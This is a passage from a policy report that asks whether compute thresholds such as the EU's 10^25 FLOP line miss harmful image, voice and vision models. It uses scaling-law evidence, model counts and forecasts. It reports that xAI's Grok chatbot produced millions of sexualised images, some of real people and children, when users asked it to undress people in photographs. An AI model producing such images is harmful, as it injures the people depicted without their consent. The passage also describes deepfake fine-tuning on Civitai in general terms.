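| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 2.21 | 2.2% |
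| Video, 64 × 64 pixels, compressed | 0.14 | 0.95 | 9% |

Text gains the most from compute in the last column, which treats all the data alike. The image models were already close to their loss floors, while the language models were so far from theirs that Henighan and colleagues could not estimate it. The exponents alone seem to show a larger benefit for images and video, but they are not comparable with the exponent for text, because they describe only the loss above the floor and the one for text describes the whole loss.

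These results fit the idea that language models keep benefiting from extra compute for longer than image models do, but they do not prove it. The images were tiny, and the exponent fell as the resolution rose. Henighan and colleagues expected that images of practical size would need far larger models to get as close to the lowest achievable loss. They also retrained their image models to classify photographs, and larger models kept improving at this even after their loss in generating images had levelled off. The last small improvements in loss may therefore reflect much of the useful information in an image.

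The ideal number of parameters for a given amount of compute grew roughly as the 0.7th power of compute for every kind of data, with fitted exponents between 0.64 and 0.75. A developer with ten times as much compute should have made the model about five times larger, whether it was for text or images. The best balance between model size and data therefore did not favour small image models either.

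Zhai and colleagues studied image classification instead of generation. They trained vision transformers with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion images. Training took the equivalent of less than one day to more than 10,000 days on a single core of a Google TPU v3 chip. They measured the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

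The error followed a power law over a more than hundredfold range of compute, as it does in language models, but the curve flattened at both ends. The smallest models did better than the power law predicted, since even a trivial guess is sometimes right. The largest models did worse than it predicted, and the fitted curve levelled off above zero error. Zhai and colleagues took this as support for the view that ImageNet has a performance ceiling.

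More recent work suggests that a model trained on text and images together benefits from compute much as a language model does. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) covers models trained on both kinds of data from the start, rather than built on a finished language model. Their loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.049, almost the same as GPT-3's 0.048. The exponent was almost the same with or without a separate component for processing images. However, 0.049 is an average over plain text, captioned images and documents that mix the two, and the exponent varied between these kinds of data, so the average is weak evidence of how quickly the handling of images improves.

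None of these studies tested diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise. The exponents may also depend on how researchers fit them. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argues that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it predicts results for larger models outside the fitted data, which is a stronger test than a close fit to the models already trained. That caution applies to the last column of the table.

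### Weighing the explanations

The clearest evidence that some tasks saturate comes from ViT-22B, which has 5.5 times as many parameters as ViT-e, the previous largest vision transformer. Djolonga and colleagues kept both models fixed and trained a simple classifier on top of each. ViT-22B reached 89.51% accuracy on ImageNet, only slightly above ViT-e's 89.26%. When they trained both models in full on ImageNet, using larger images, ViT-22B scored 90.62%, slightly below ViT-e's 90.70%.

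Other image tasks did benefit from the larger model. On ObjectNet, a harder test with photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, its accuracy with the simple classifier rose from 71.54% to 74.30%. ViT-22B was also better than an earlier, smaller model at marking the objects in a picture when trained on only 1,200 labelled examples, though the advantage disappeared with more examples. Saturation is therefore a good explanation for why developers lost interest in larger image classifiers, but it does not mean that vision as a whole has stopped benefiting from scale.

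Zhai and colleagues found direct evidence that a lack of data can hold back large vision models. A model with 303 million parameters could not get below 27% error with only 30 million images, but reached 19% with a larger collection. Their largest models still improved when the number of images grew from 1 billion to 3 billion. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) cites these results as evidence that data remain the limiting factor even with billions of images.

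Developers did not necessarily run out of images. In 2022 Google built a collection of 10 billion captioned images to train PaLI, a model that answers questions about pictures, but used only 1.6 billion of them in the main training run, according to *Compute-intensive models*. Useful labels may have been scarcer than images. Google's models up to ViT-22B learned from pictures that a partly automatic process had sorted into about 30,000 categories. Training a language model requires no labels, because the next word in the text serves as the answer.

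Technical problems held vision models back for a time. When Djolonga and colleagues scaled up the standard design, training broke down at around 8 billion parameters because some values in the attention step grew without limit. They solved this by rescaling the values before that step, and concluded that vision had potential for "LLM-like" scaling. However, Epoch AI's series shows no larger standalone image-analysis model after theirs.

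Cost is unlikely to explain why vision models have used less compute than language models. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, ViT-22B's training compute would cost about $270,000, and ten times as much would cost $2.7 million. Google was already spending far more on language models. It evidently saw better uses for the compute, which suggests that it expected low returns from larger vision models, though those returns could have been scientific or commercial.

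The evidence on commercial returns is circumstantial. Companies developed 71 of the 81 models above 10^23 FLOP that Rahman and colleagues counted in April 2024, and they presumably used compute where they expected revenue. Rahman and colleagues also describe multimodal models as more useful than pure language models, which would give companies a reason to add vision to a chatbot instead of selling it separately. But neither their count nor the scaling studies compare revenue from different kinds of model. Image and video generators are also commercial products, and their developers often keep training details secret, so it is hard to tell whether they invest little in training or just disclose little about it.

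The move of vision work into language models is easier to document, since a growing share of large models combine the two. This move also affects how analysts count compute. Google trained the image-processing part of PaLI first, using 1.07 × 10^23 of the model's total 1.69 × 10^23 FLOP. That part alone used more compute than CoCa, the largest model in Epoch AI's vision series for 2022. Counting it as a vision model would lower that year's ratio of training compute between the largest language and vision models from 37 to 25.

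In other multimodal models, images account for very little of the compute. Ovis-7B, a 2024 model that answers questions about pictures, is built on a language model that took 1.68 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Training it to handle images took 15 hours on 128 H100 chips, which comes to 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% utilisation, or about 1% of the total. Epoch AI believes that GPT-4 also used much less compute on images than on text. A multimodal model's total compute can therefore be very large even if little of it was used for vision.

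### Are video and world models catching up?

Video generators and world models, which predict how a scene or environment will change, are the most likely to close the gap with language models, but the documented figures show no narrowing by early 2025. From ViT-22B in February 2023 to Nvidia's Cosmos in January 2025, the compute of the largest documented vision or video model grew 16-fold, using the corrected figure for ViT-22B. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, the compute of the largest language model grew 17-fold. The largest language model used about 55 times as much compute as the largest documented vision or video model at the start of this period and about 56 times as much at the end.

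The ratio appears to fall from 110 to 56 only with Epoch AI's lower figure for ViT-22B, which is probably an error. If Cosmos used a third of its model family's compute, rather than the fifth that Epoch AI assumed, the ratio in early 2025 was about 34.

The gap may have narrowed more in models whose developers do not publish figures. If Google's video generator Veo 3 was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is possible but unconfirmed, Grok 4 used only about 17 times as much. Epoch AI's series ends in September 2025, so it does not cover the video and world models of 2026.

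A lack of video is unlikely to prevent further growth. Henighan and colleagues represented each small video frame with 256 tokens. At 24 frames per second, an hour of video would contain 22 million tokens. About 700,000 hours would match the 15.6 trillion tokens that Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. Larger frames would need more tokens each, so fewer hours would be enough.

But a token of video seems to contain less new information than a token from a still image, because each frame closely resembles the one before it, so a model can predict most of the next frame from earlier ones. Henighan and colleagues compressed video frames and still images in the same way and found floors of about 1 for video and 4 for images. They used only about 100 hours of video, so their results offer little guidance on what a developer would gain from training on hundreds of thousands of hours.

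## Which models a threshold is meant to catch

A training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses almost every standalone model for images, speech or medicine. ViT-22B, the largest documented vision model, used about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4% of the threshold. Whether this is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. Critics who say it misses important models may mean models that lead their fields, have many users, have already been used to do serious harm, or could cause harm on a large scale.

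### Four meanings of "important"

A model can be important in one of these ways but not in the others. The table gives four examples, of which the medical model is hypothetical. Aramco Metabrain is a language model from the Saudi oil company Aramco.

| Model | Leads its field | Widely used | Linked to serious harm | Could cause large-scale harm | Above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | In 2022, among downloadable models | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
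| Voice-cloning model used for fraud | Not necessarily | Varies | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Vision model that reads medical scans | Possibly | Possibly | Depends on its errors | Unlikely | No |
| Aramco Metabrain | No | Probably not | No known case | Unknown without testing | Yes, by a rough estimate |

Only Aramco Metabrain crosses the threshold, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, although it may well have the fewest users of the four. Catching only that model seems a strange way to reduce harm today, but it makes more sense if the aim is to test models for dangerous abilities before anyone misuses them.

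Leading a field is the weakest reason for regulating a model. When Rahman and colleagues made their count in April 2024, ViT-22B still held the record on ObjectNet, the test with objects in unusual positions. But recognising a chair on its side does not make a model dangerous. The EU's systemic-risk tier is for models that match or exceed the most advanced general-purpose models, so it was not meant to cover the best model in a narrow field.

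Wide use is a better reason, because a fault in a popular model affects more people. By early 2025, users were downloading one version of Stable Diffusion more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since one person or an automated program can download a model many times, but Stable Diffusion clearly reached far more people than some models above the threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while Meta was still training it and it had no public users. A model with few users can still contribute to large-scale harm, because its developer may release it later, someone may steal it, or a single user may be enough to cause a disaster.

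The risk from the medical model depends on its setting. If a hospital uses it to look for tumours, a missed tumour could lead to a patient's death. The danger is greater if the model is less accurate for that hospital's patients or if no doctor checks its results, neither of which can be determined from its training compute.

### Serious harm from models with little compute

Image generators have the best-documented record of harm at low compute. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied publicly downloadable models that people had adapted to produce pictures of particular individuals. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

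Hawkins and colleagues then labelled by hand a smaller set of variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer image generator. Of the 2,083 variants that targeted identifiable people, 96% targeted women. Many had tags or descriptions that hinted at sexual use, which Civitai's rules forbid for real people. The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so their figures measure how available the tools are, not how many abusive pictures people made with them.

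Making one of these variants takes very little computation. Most use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. According to the guides and model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues collected, 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes can be enough. Even an A100 running at full speed performs only 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP in 15 minutes, about one two-hundred-thousandth of the 6 × 10^22 FLOP used to train Stable Diffusion. A legislature could not enforce a threshold low enough to cover the people who make these variants.

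The largest recent episode involved a company far above the thresholds. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok asked it to undress people in photographs or pose them sexually, and it posted the results on the social network X. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images from an 11-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3.0 million in all.

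Neither total is a count of images made without consent. The Center did not look at users' prompts, so its estimate includes invented people as well as real ones, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. The Center also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. Even if only a small fraction of the 3.0 million images depicted real people, there could be many victims.

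When this happened, the language model Grok 4, trained with 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, was well above both the EU's and California's thresholds. The chatbot's image generator may be a separate model, and xAI does not seem to have published its training compute. But the thresholds already covered xAI because of Grok 4, so lowering them would not have added a new developer. A rule or safeguard against this particular use was missing.

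The harm from voice cloning is harder to measure. According to PPC Land, the FBI's 2025 figures were the first to count AI-related fraud separately, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Just over $5 million of that came from distress scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in an emergency. But cloned voices probably played a part in more of the losses, because investment fraud accounted for $632 million and some of those schemes used faked voices and videos of celebrities or executives.

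These figures are probably undercounts. FBI analysts applied the AI label only when the complaint mentioned AI, and victims do not notice a good fake. Some victims may also have blamed AI wrongly, but such cases are unlikely to offset the ones that were missed. The figures do not identify the models the criminals used. Epoch AI found no audio model above 10^25 FLOP in its mid-2025 search, so unless the criminals used the voice functions of a large chatbot, their tools were almost certainly below the EU's threshold.

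### Why equal compute does not mean equal risk

In Epoch AI's data, training Stable Diffusion took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly less than the 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP for the median language model of 2021 and 2022. Yet people used Stable Diffusion to make sexual deepfakes, which a text-only language model of any size cannot produce.

Scaling laws measure how well a model predicts its own kind of data. An image generator with a lower error makes more convincing images, while a language model with a lower error gets better at whatever people express in text, including computer code, chemistry and persuasion. More compute can therefore give a language model new kinds of dangerous ability, but it mostly makes an image generator better at the one it has. This is part of the reason compute may rank models by danger within each group but not across the two.

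Some harms also require only modest quality. A sexual deepfake harms the victim once people recognise them, and better lighting or more accurate hands hardly make it worse. In its model card for Stable Diffusion, CompVis warned that the model might not generate faces properly, and listed impersonating people without their consent as a misuse. Users overcame the problem with faces by fine-tuning the model on photographs of the person they wanted to depict. For this kind of abuse, the fact that anyone could download and alter the model mattered more than the amount of compute used to train it.

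Compute can also be a misleading way to compare language models. Hooker notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B, which took about five times as much compute (3.8 × 10^24 FLOP). She accepts that some risks grow with size. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more of the rare, possibly private, details in their training data. But these effects appear in models far below 10^25 FLOP and show no particular change at that threshold.

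### The reply that a threshold is only a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for risk and admit that some low-compute models could present significant risks, but they defend thresholds for a narrower purpose. They argue that a policymaker should first choose the risk to counter, then work out which models could pose it, which measurable feature those models share, at what value of that feature the concern begins, and what developers of models above that value should have to do. Their own concern is large-scale harm to society from advanced general-purpose models, and the feature they use to identify those models is training compute.

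A crude measure such as compute can justify cheap and provisional duties, but expensive or permanent ones need better evidence, such as test results. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but would let the developer drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. The EU already lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP.

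Other areas of regulation use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and only then fully assesses the risk to wildlife. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their risks. Reaching that threshold does not in itself make a platform dangerous, and smaller platforms can also cause harm.

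In Heim and Koessler's scheme, models that the filter leaves out fall under other rules. The law should regulate how people use a model when the danger comes from that use, as in hiring, education or public services. Duties on problems that every general-purpose model raises, such as copyright and privacy, should apply to all of those models. Criminal law and the law on compensation for harm should not depend on compute. They conclude that most AI rules should not depend on it either.

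*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, defends thresholds on similar grounds. Written when GPT-4 was a current model, it argues that abilities such as helping to design biological weapons will probably appear first in the most advanced language models, and that these have consistently used the most training compute. The second claim is weaker now, because McCandlish says that some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. This is a reason to doubt where regulators have set the threshold for language models, but the rule is still not meant to catch image generators.

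Heim and Koessler say that more capable models are riskier partly because more people will use and rely on them, so a fault such as biased output will affect more people. By that reasoning, a very popular image generator could also cause large-scale harm, through many separate injuries rather than one catastrophe. The EU can put a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk tier based on criteria that include its number of users, but a narrower model does not qualify however popular it is.

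Thresholds are also meant to prevent harms that models other than language models can cause. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists disinformation and surveillance alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Fake video and cloned voices can be used for disinformation, and face recognition, a task for vision models, can be used for surveillance. Heim and Koessler could answer that these harms depend mostly on who uses the model and how, which is why they would regulate the use, but that works only if rules for those uses exist.

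### Hooker's objection

Hooker thinks compute thresholds direct attention to the wrong models. When she wrote in 2024, no model in use met the threshold of Executive Order 14110 and only a handful met the EU's. She concluded that governments were guarding against risks that future models might bring while neglecting the considerable harms of existing ones. Governments have few technical experts, so focusing on future models leaves less time for existing ones. She asks governments to say openly which future risks justify that focus.

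Hooker's point that the EU's threshold mainly concerns future models is out of date, because several of the most widely used language models now exceed 10^25 FLOP. The threshold still leaves out the image and voice models behind much of the documented harm, and staff are still scarce. Hooker proposes that regulators use an index of several measures to select the riskiest 5% to 10% of models for examination each year. She also suggests comparing specialised models with one another, so that a popular image generator could receive attention for standing out among image generators, even if it were small compared with a language model.

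Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds can and should do. They are right that a first filter does not need to catch every harmful model. But they describe how a threshold should fit into a complete set of AI laws, while Hooker describes governments that adopted thresholds before the other laws were in place. For example, the EU had no ban on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes when her essay appeared in July 2024.

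### Whether the other rules exist

The EU now has such a ban. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, and its ban on sexual deepfakes has applied since 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text, which forbids anyone to sell, supply or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

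The ban applies regardless of training compute. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it covers systems designed to make such material, and also other systems if the material is a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable and effective safeguards. The ban could therefore apply to a general image generator or a chatbot like Grok even if its developer never intended that use. Heim and Koessler's reply depends on this kind of rule, which for image generators is much better targeted than a lower threshold would be.

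But the ban came late, taking effect four years after the first "Celebrity" model appeared on Civitai in November 2022. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it in March 2026, and the European Parliament put forward a similar one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council acted about two months after the Grok episode, which suggests that the scandal prompted the rule and that the EU had no earlier plan to fill the gap.

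NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into enforcement, that nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing people in photographs were still accessible in the EU. It is too early to judge the law, but the report shows that passing the ban did not by itself remove the services.

Downloadable models are a more lasting difficulty. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. A company can apply both on its own servers, but someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home can leave them out. The ban also refers to AI systems, and it is not yet clear whether a small LoRA file on a sharing site counts as one. Someone who used the file to make a nude picture of a real woman would be breaking the law, but the police would have to find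 him to enforce it.

Labelling rules are broader and weaker. Providers of generative AI must give their output a machine-readable mark showing that it is artificial. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, and Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover. Marking may help a news organisation or social network detect a fake video. It does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who suffers whether or not the file is marked, and nothing for a grandmother who hears a cloned voice on the phone. Criminals can also choose tools that omit the mark.

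Protection against the misuse of cloned voices therefore comes mostly from older laws. Fraud is a crime whatever tools the criminal uses, and in August 2025 a court in Berlin held that copying someone's voice with AI without permission violated that person's rights. These laws punish the user after the fact but put little pressure on the voice model's developer to prevent misuse. A threshold with safety duties would create that pressure if it applied to the model.

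The AI Act's rules for the medical vision model will take effect last. A model that serves as a medical device will usually count as high-risk under the Act. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because technical standards were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices. Medical-device law gives patients some protection in the meantime, but the rules for high-risk uses, which Heim and Koessler cite as the complement to thresholds, do not yet apply.

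Outside the EU, governments responded to Grok with more general powers. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and that the UK communications regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation that could lead to a fine of 10% of the company's worldwide revenue. On 14 January, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. Public pressure and the threat of penalties under existing laws seem to have brought about this restriction within weeks, without any reference to compute.

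### When missing an image model is a failure

A threshold meant to find general-purpose models with dangerous abilities can miss Stable Diffusion without failing. It would fail if an image, voice or video model below the threshold could cause a catastrophe largely by itself. The most likely example is disinformation, such as a fake recording of a head of state during a military crisis. The deepfake and fraud cases of 2025 and 2026 were many separate crimes rather than a single catastrophe, and their victims needed protection from particular uses of these models.

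If a threshold is meant to reduce the harm AI does now, it fails when it misses image and voice models, but lowering it is a poor remedy. Even a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would miss Stable Diffusion, and no workable threshold would catch the variants people make from it in 15 minutes. If a government relied on a compute threshold as its main AI law, people harmed by these models would have only whatever criminal and online-safety laws already existed to protect them.

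A threshold that misses these models also fails if regulators want to know what the leading or most popular models in each field can do. Bans on particular outputs do not fill this gap, because legislators write them after recognising a harm. The EU banned sexual deepfakes after millions of images had drawn attention to them. A duty to notify the regulator and test widely used image generators might have revealed the problem earlier, but it would have needed a trigger other than 10^25 FLOP.

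## The argument against a single threshold

A compute threshold low enough to cover Stable Diffusion, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, would also cover AFM-on-device, a language model that Apple built to run on its own devices and that took 4.5 × 10^23. Few legislators would want to put Apple's model under a law on dangerous AI just to reach an image generator. According to the argument against a single threshold, conflicts of this kind are unavoidable. It has four premises:

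1. Training compute differs widely between modalities.
2. Some models in other modalities warrant the rule although they took little compute.
3. Many language models that took more compute do not warrant it.
4. Applying the rule to those language models is costly.

If all four are true, a high threshold misses models that the rule should cover, while a low one captures many that it has no reason to cover and creates a burden large enough to matter.

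### When a single number would work

Suppose a rule applies to every model whose training compute exceeds a threshold T. To avoid under-inclusion, T must be below the compute of every model that warrants the rule. To avoid over-inclusion, T must be at or above the compute of every model that does not. Both are possible only if:

highest compute of any model that does not warrant the rule < lowest compute of any model that does

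A single threshold T fails if even one model that warrants the rule used less training compute than one that does not. If Stable Diffusion warrants the rule and AFM-on-device, which used more compute, does not, no value of T classifies both correctly.

Differences between modalities make wrongly ordered pairs of models common and put the two models far apart in compute. This step doesn't strictly depend on those differences, since two language models can also be in the wrong order. If image generators took nearly as much compute as language models, a slightly lower threshold would correct most of the errors. But Stable Diffusion's training compute was less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and many language models lie in between.

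It is also unreasonable to expect any legal threshold to sort cases perfectly. Speed limits restrict some drivers who would have been safe at higher speeds, but we keep them anyway. A fairer test is whether lowering T would prevent enough harm to justify covering the extra models. On that test, covering a few language models by mistake would be acceptable if it meant reaching an important image generator, but covering hundreds might not be. The answer therefore depends on how many models there are at each compute level and on what the rule requires of their developers.

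A single threshold could work if the rule were meant only for general-purpose models, as Heim and Koessler intend, because the rule would then not need to cover Stable Diffusion. It could also work if the other models worth regulating took about as much compute to train as the leading language models, as some video generators may already do.

### Counting models at five thresholds

The table counts the models in Epoch AI's language and vision series that each threshold would have covered. A model counts if its estimated training compute is at or above the threshold, and five models have rounded estimates exactly on one. The latest model in the two series is Qwen3-Max, from 5 September 2025.

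| Threshold (FLOP) | Language | Language and vision | Vision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 116 | 38 | 12 | 166 |
| 10^23 | 90 | 28 | 3 | 121 |
| 10^24 | 55 | 22 | 2 | 79 |
| 10^25 | 11 | 12 | 0 | 23 |
| 10^26 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

No model in the vision series reaches 10^25 FLOP. The series includes LLaVA-OV-72B, which is a language model with image input. Counting only standalone vision models lowers the number in each of the top three rows by one and leaves only Movie Gen Video at 10^24.

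The next table names the models closest to each threshold.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Closest model below | Closest at or above | Closest standalone vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | PLATO-XL, 9.9 × 10^21 | CLIP, 1.0 × 10^22 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d, 8.7 × 10^21 |
| 10^23 | GPT-NeoX-20B, 9.3 × 10^22 | Meena and OpenVLA, 1.1 × 10^23 | CoCa, 7.3 × 10^22 |
| 10^24 | Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, 8.6 × 10^23 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan and InternLM, 1.0 × 10^24 | Movie Gen Video, 1.6 × 10^24 |
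| 10^25 | Reka Core, 8.4 × 10^24 | Inflection-2 and Aramco Metabrain, 1.0 × 10^25 | Movie Gen Video, 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5, 2.1 × 10^26 | Movie Gen Video, 1.6 × 10^24 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 would add 98 models. Only two of them, ViT-22B and Movie Gen Video, are standalone vision models, and the other 96 process language. Lowering it further to 10^22 would add another 45 models, nine of which are vision models, so vision models make up a larger share of the second group.

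However, those nine models are weak evidence that a lower threshold would do any good. They date from 2019 to 2022, and most are research models for classifying photographs, such as Noisy Student and CoCa, which a law on dangerous AI has little apparent reason to cover. The image generators and voice models that people have used to do harm are mostly missing from the series, so the table supports the premises about language models much better than the claim that other models warrant the rule.

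A better test starts from a model with a record of misuse, such as Stable Diffusion. A threshold just below its 6 × 10^22 FLOP would also capture 108 models in the language and language-and-vision series that were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The oldest is Meena, Google's chatbot from January 2020. Others include BloombergGPT, which the news company Bloomberg trained for financial text, and the open model BLOOM. Anyone who wants a single threshold to cover Stable Diffusion has to accept that it will cover these models too, or argue that it should.

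Some of the 108 models may warrant the rule. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model, took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24. Both fall below the 10^25 threshold but are far more recent than Inflection-2, which is above it. A regulator worried about capable language models might want to cover them, so it would be wrong to treat all 108 as over-inclusion. The assumption that many of these models do not warrant the rule is safest for the older ones below 10^24 FLOP.

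The argument is much less convincing for video, and a legislator who cared about video but not about images or voices could perhaps use a single threshold. By the lower of Epoch AI's two estimates, Movie Gen Video took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a threshold just below that would also capture 44 language-processing models that took less than 10^25. But if the higher estimate, slightly under 10^25, is right, a threshold of 9 × 10^24 might capture Movie Gen Video without adding any language models from the series. A threshold of 10^25 may already capture Sora and Veo 3, since Epoch AI guesses that both exceed it.

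These counts are rough because even Epoch AI's best estimates may be wrong by a factor of three. Of the 23 models at or above 10^25, 14 are within a factor of three of it, as are another 25 models below it. The total at or above 10^25 could therefore shift by several models in either direction, and a developer and a regulator might disagree in good faith about whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

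The series also omit many smaller models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, but only 156 of them met its criteria for notable models. It adds that the true number at that level could easily be four times as high as projections based on notable models. Few developers can train a model with 10^25 FLOP without attracting attention, so the count at that level is more complete. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 would therefore probably add well over 98 models.

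### How many models will cross the thresholds

A fixed threshold captures more models every year because training compute keeps growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI forecast how many models a fixed threshold will capture. The table gives their median estimate of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

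| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The median number of new models above 10^25 rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. Growth slows in percentage terms, but a regulator still has more new models to deal with each year.

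Kumar and Manning started from the world's total supply of AI computation. Compute used to train notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis projected growth of 3.4-fold a year for AI work of all kinds. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a combined estimate of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this supply to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for release in the following two years. The rest would go to running models and research experiments.

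Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used around 90% of all training compute, and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest used about 9%. They assumed this pattern would continue. They also had to guess the largest model's share of the total, and drew values mostly between 5% and 50%. A small share implies that many developers can train models of similar size, which raises the count. They ran the simulation a thousand times, filling each size range with models until its compute ran out.

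Their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% intervals. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. For 2024, which they left out of the fit, the median estimate of 23 models above 10^25 is close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found. But they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value, which made the task easier.

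The most recent full count appears to be Epoch AI's from mid-2025, which lists 33 models above 10^25. Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, both in the language and vision series, bring the total to at least 35 by early September. That is slightly behind a steady rise from 23 to 45, but well within the forecast's range. Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are the three models in the series above 10^26. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list adds a speculative fourth, Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26.

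In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Its conservative scenario, in which investment stalls, gave about 10, and its aggressive scenario gave about 80. Its median projection for 2030 was 235. Epoch AI used a different method, based on the cost of the largest computing cluster, the price of chips and the length of training runs. But both forecasts use the same database of notable models and assume rapid growth in training compute, so their agreement is not strong evidence that they are right.

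Neither forecast estimates how many models a law will cover. Kumar and Manning point out that some models above 10^25 will be available only in countries such as China, outside the reach of EU and US law. But a law may apply to companies that modify someone else's model, which their method does not count. They also thought it unclear whether the AI Act would treat image and video generators as general-purpose models.

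There are also far fewer companies than models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from only 12 developers, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accounted for 19 of them. A company can write one safety policy for all its models, but more models still require more testing, because each new one may have abilities that the last one lacked.

### What it costs to be covered

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates that the computation for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, almost the same as Heim and Koessler's estimate. He then multiplies by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gives $10.4 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26.

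While Executive Order 14110 was still in force, Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. Many had already spent $10 million on a training run, but very few had spent $100 million. He guessed that the French company Mistral was above the EU threshold, and Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is just above it.

How much those companies must spend on compliance depends on the duty. A duty only to notify requires a developer to estimate its compute, fill in a form and perhaps answer questions. Executive Order 14110 also required developers to share test results, and the duties in the EU's systemic-risk tier are even heavier.

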